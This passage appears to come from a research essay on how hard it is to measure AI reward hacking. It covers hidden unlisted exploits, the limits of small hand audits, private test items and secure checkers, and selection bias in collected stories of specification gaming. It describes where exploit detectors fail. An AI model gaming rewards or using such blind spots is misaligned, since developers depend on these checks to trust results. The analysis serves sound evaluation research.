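As with any list of off-target features, a falling rate of known exploits doesn't show whether unlisted ones have become more or less common. Suppose a model uses a listed exploit in 10% of runs and an unlisted one in 2%, and after more training the figures are 1% and 12%. The published rate has fallen by 90%, but the combined rate has risen from 12% to 13%. The published figures would be the same if the unlisted exploit had vanished.

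Checking runs by hand helps only a little. For the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the automatic detector had passed as clean and found no missed exploits. With a sample that small, the detector could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of the runs it passes (at 95% confidence), which is roughly the rate at which it caught exploits before the environment was made more secure. Thaman acknowledges that the detector may miss new strategies used by future models.

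Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a model to score well because it has seen them. Keeping them private doesn't help with cheating that none of the 25 scenarios makes possible or that the scoring doesn't recognize.

A separate secure checker, like the one in EleutherAI's collection, can reveal exploits that nobody has listed, but it would miss all of Xiaomi's examples because a copied fix is correct and passes any test of the code. Only a record of how the model found the fix reveals the problem.

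### Which stories people tell

Krakovna and colleagues take the length of their list as evidence that an agent can game its objective in many ways. That seems right, but the 62 entries mostly come from different systems. They show that a first exploit is common but give almost no evidence about whether a second one appears after the first is fixed.

The stories that continue past a fix are not a fair sample either. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose about a third of what they received, and a second exploit makes a better story than a patch that worked. They also explain that ordinary papers leave such episodes out because researchers consider surprise too subjective, the exploit often has nothing to do with the question under study, and the convention is to report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one.

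The effect of this selection could be large. Suppose people make 1,000 fixes, of which 800 succeed and 200 lead to a new exploit. If 1% of the successes and 10% of the failures reach a collection, it will contain 8 successes and 20 failures. New exploits would follow 71% of the fixes in the collection but only 20% of all fixes. Nobody knows the real percentages, so we can't use the three new exploits among Lehman and colleagues' eight cases to estimate how often fixes lead to new exploits.

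Developers' reports, by contrast, are more likely to overrepresent successful fixes. A company presenting a new model has more reason to describe the defences that worked than the patches that failed. Xiaomi's account is unusually open about its repeated rounds of repair, but it still ends with a success.

If researchers recorded every fix when they made it, before they knew whether the result would be worth reporting, the record would avoid the selection effect. Readers still couldn't tell which second exploits would have appeared anyway, because the record wouldn't include runs without the fixes.
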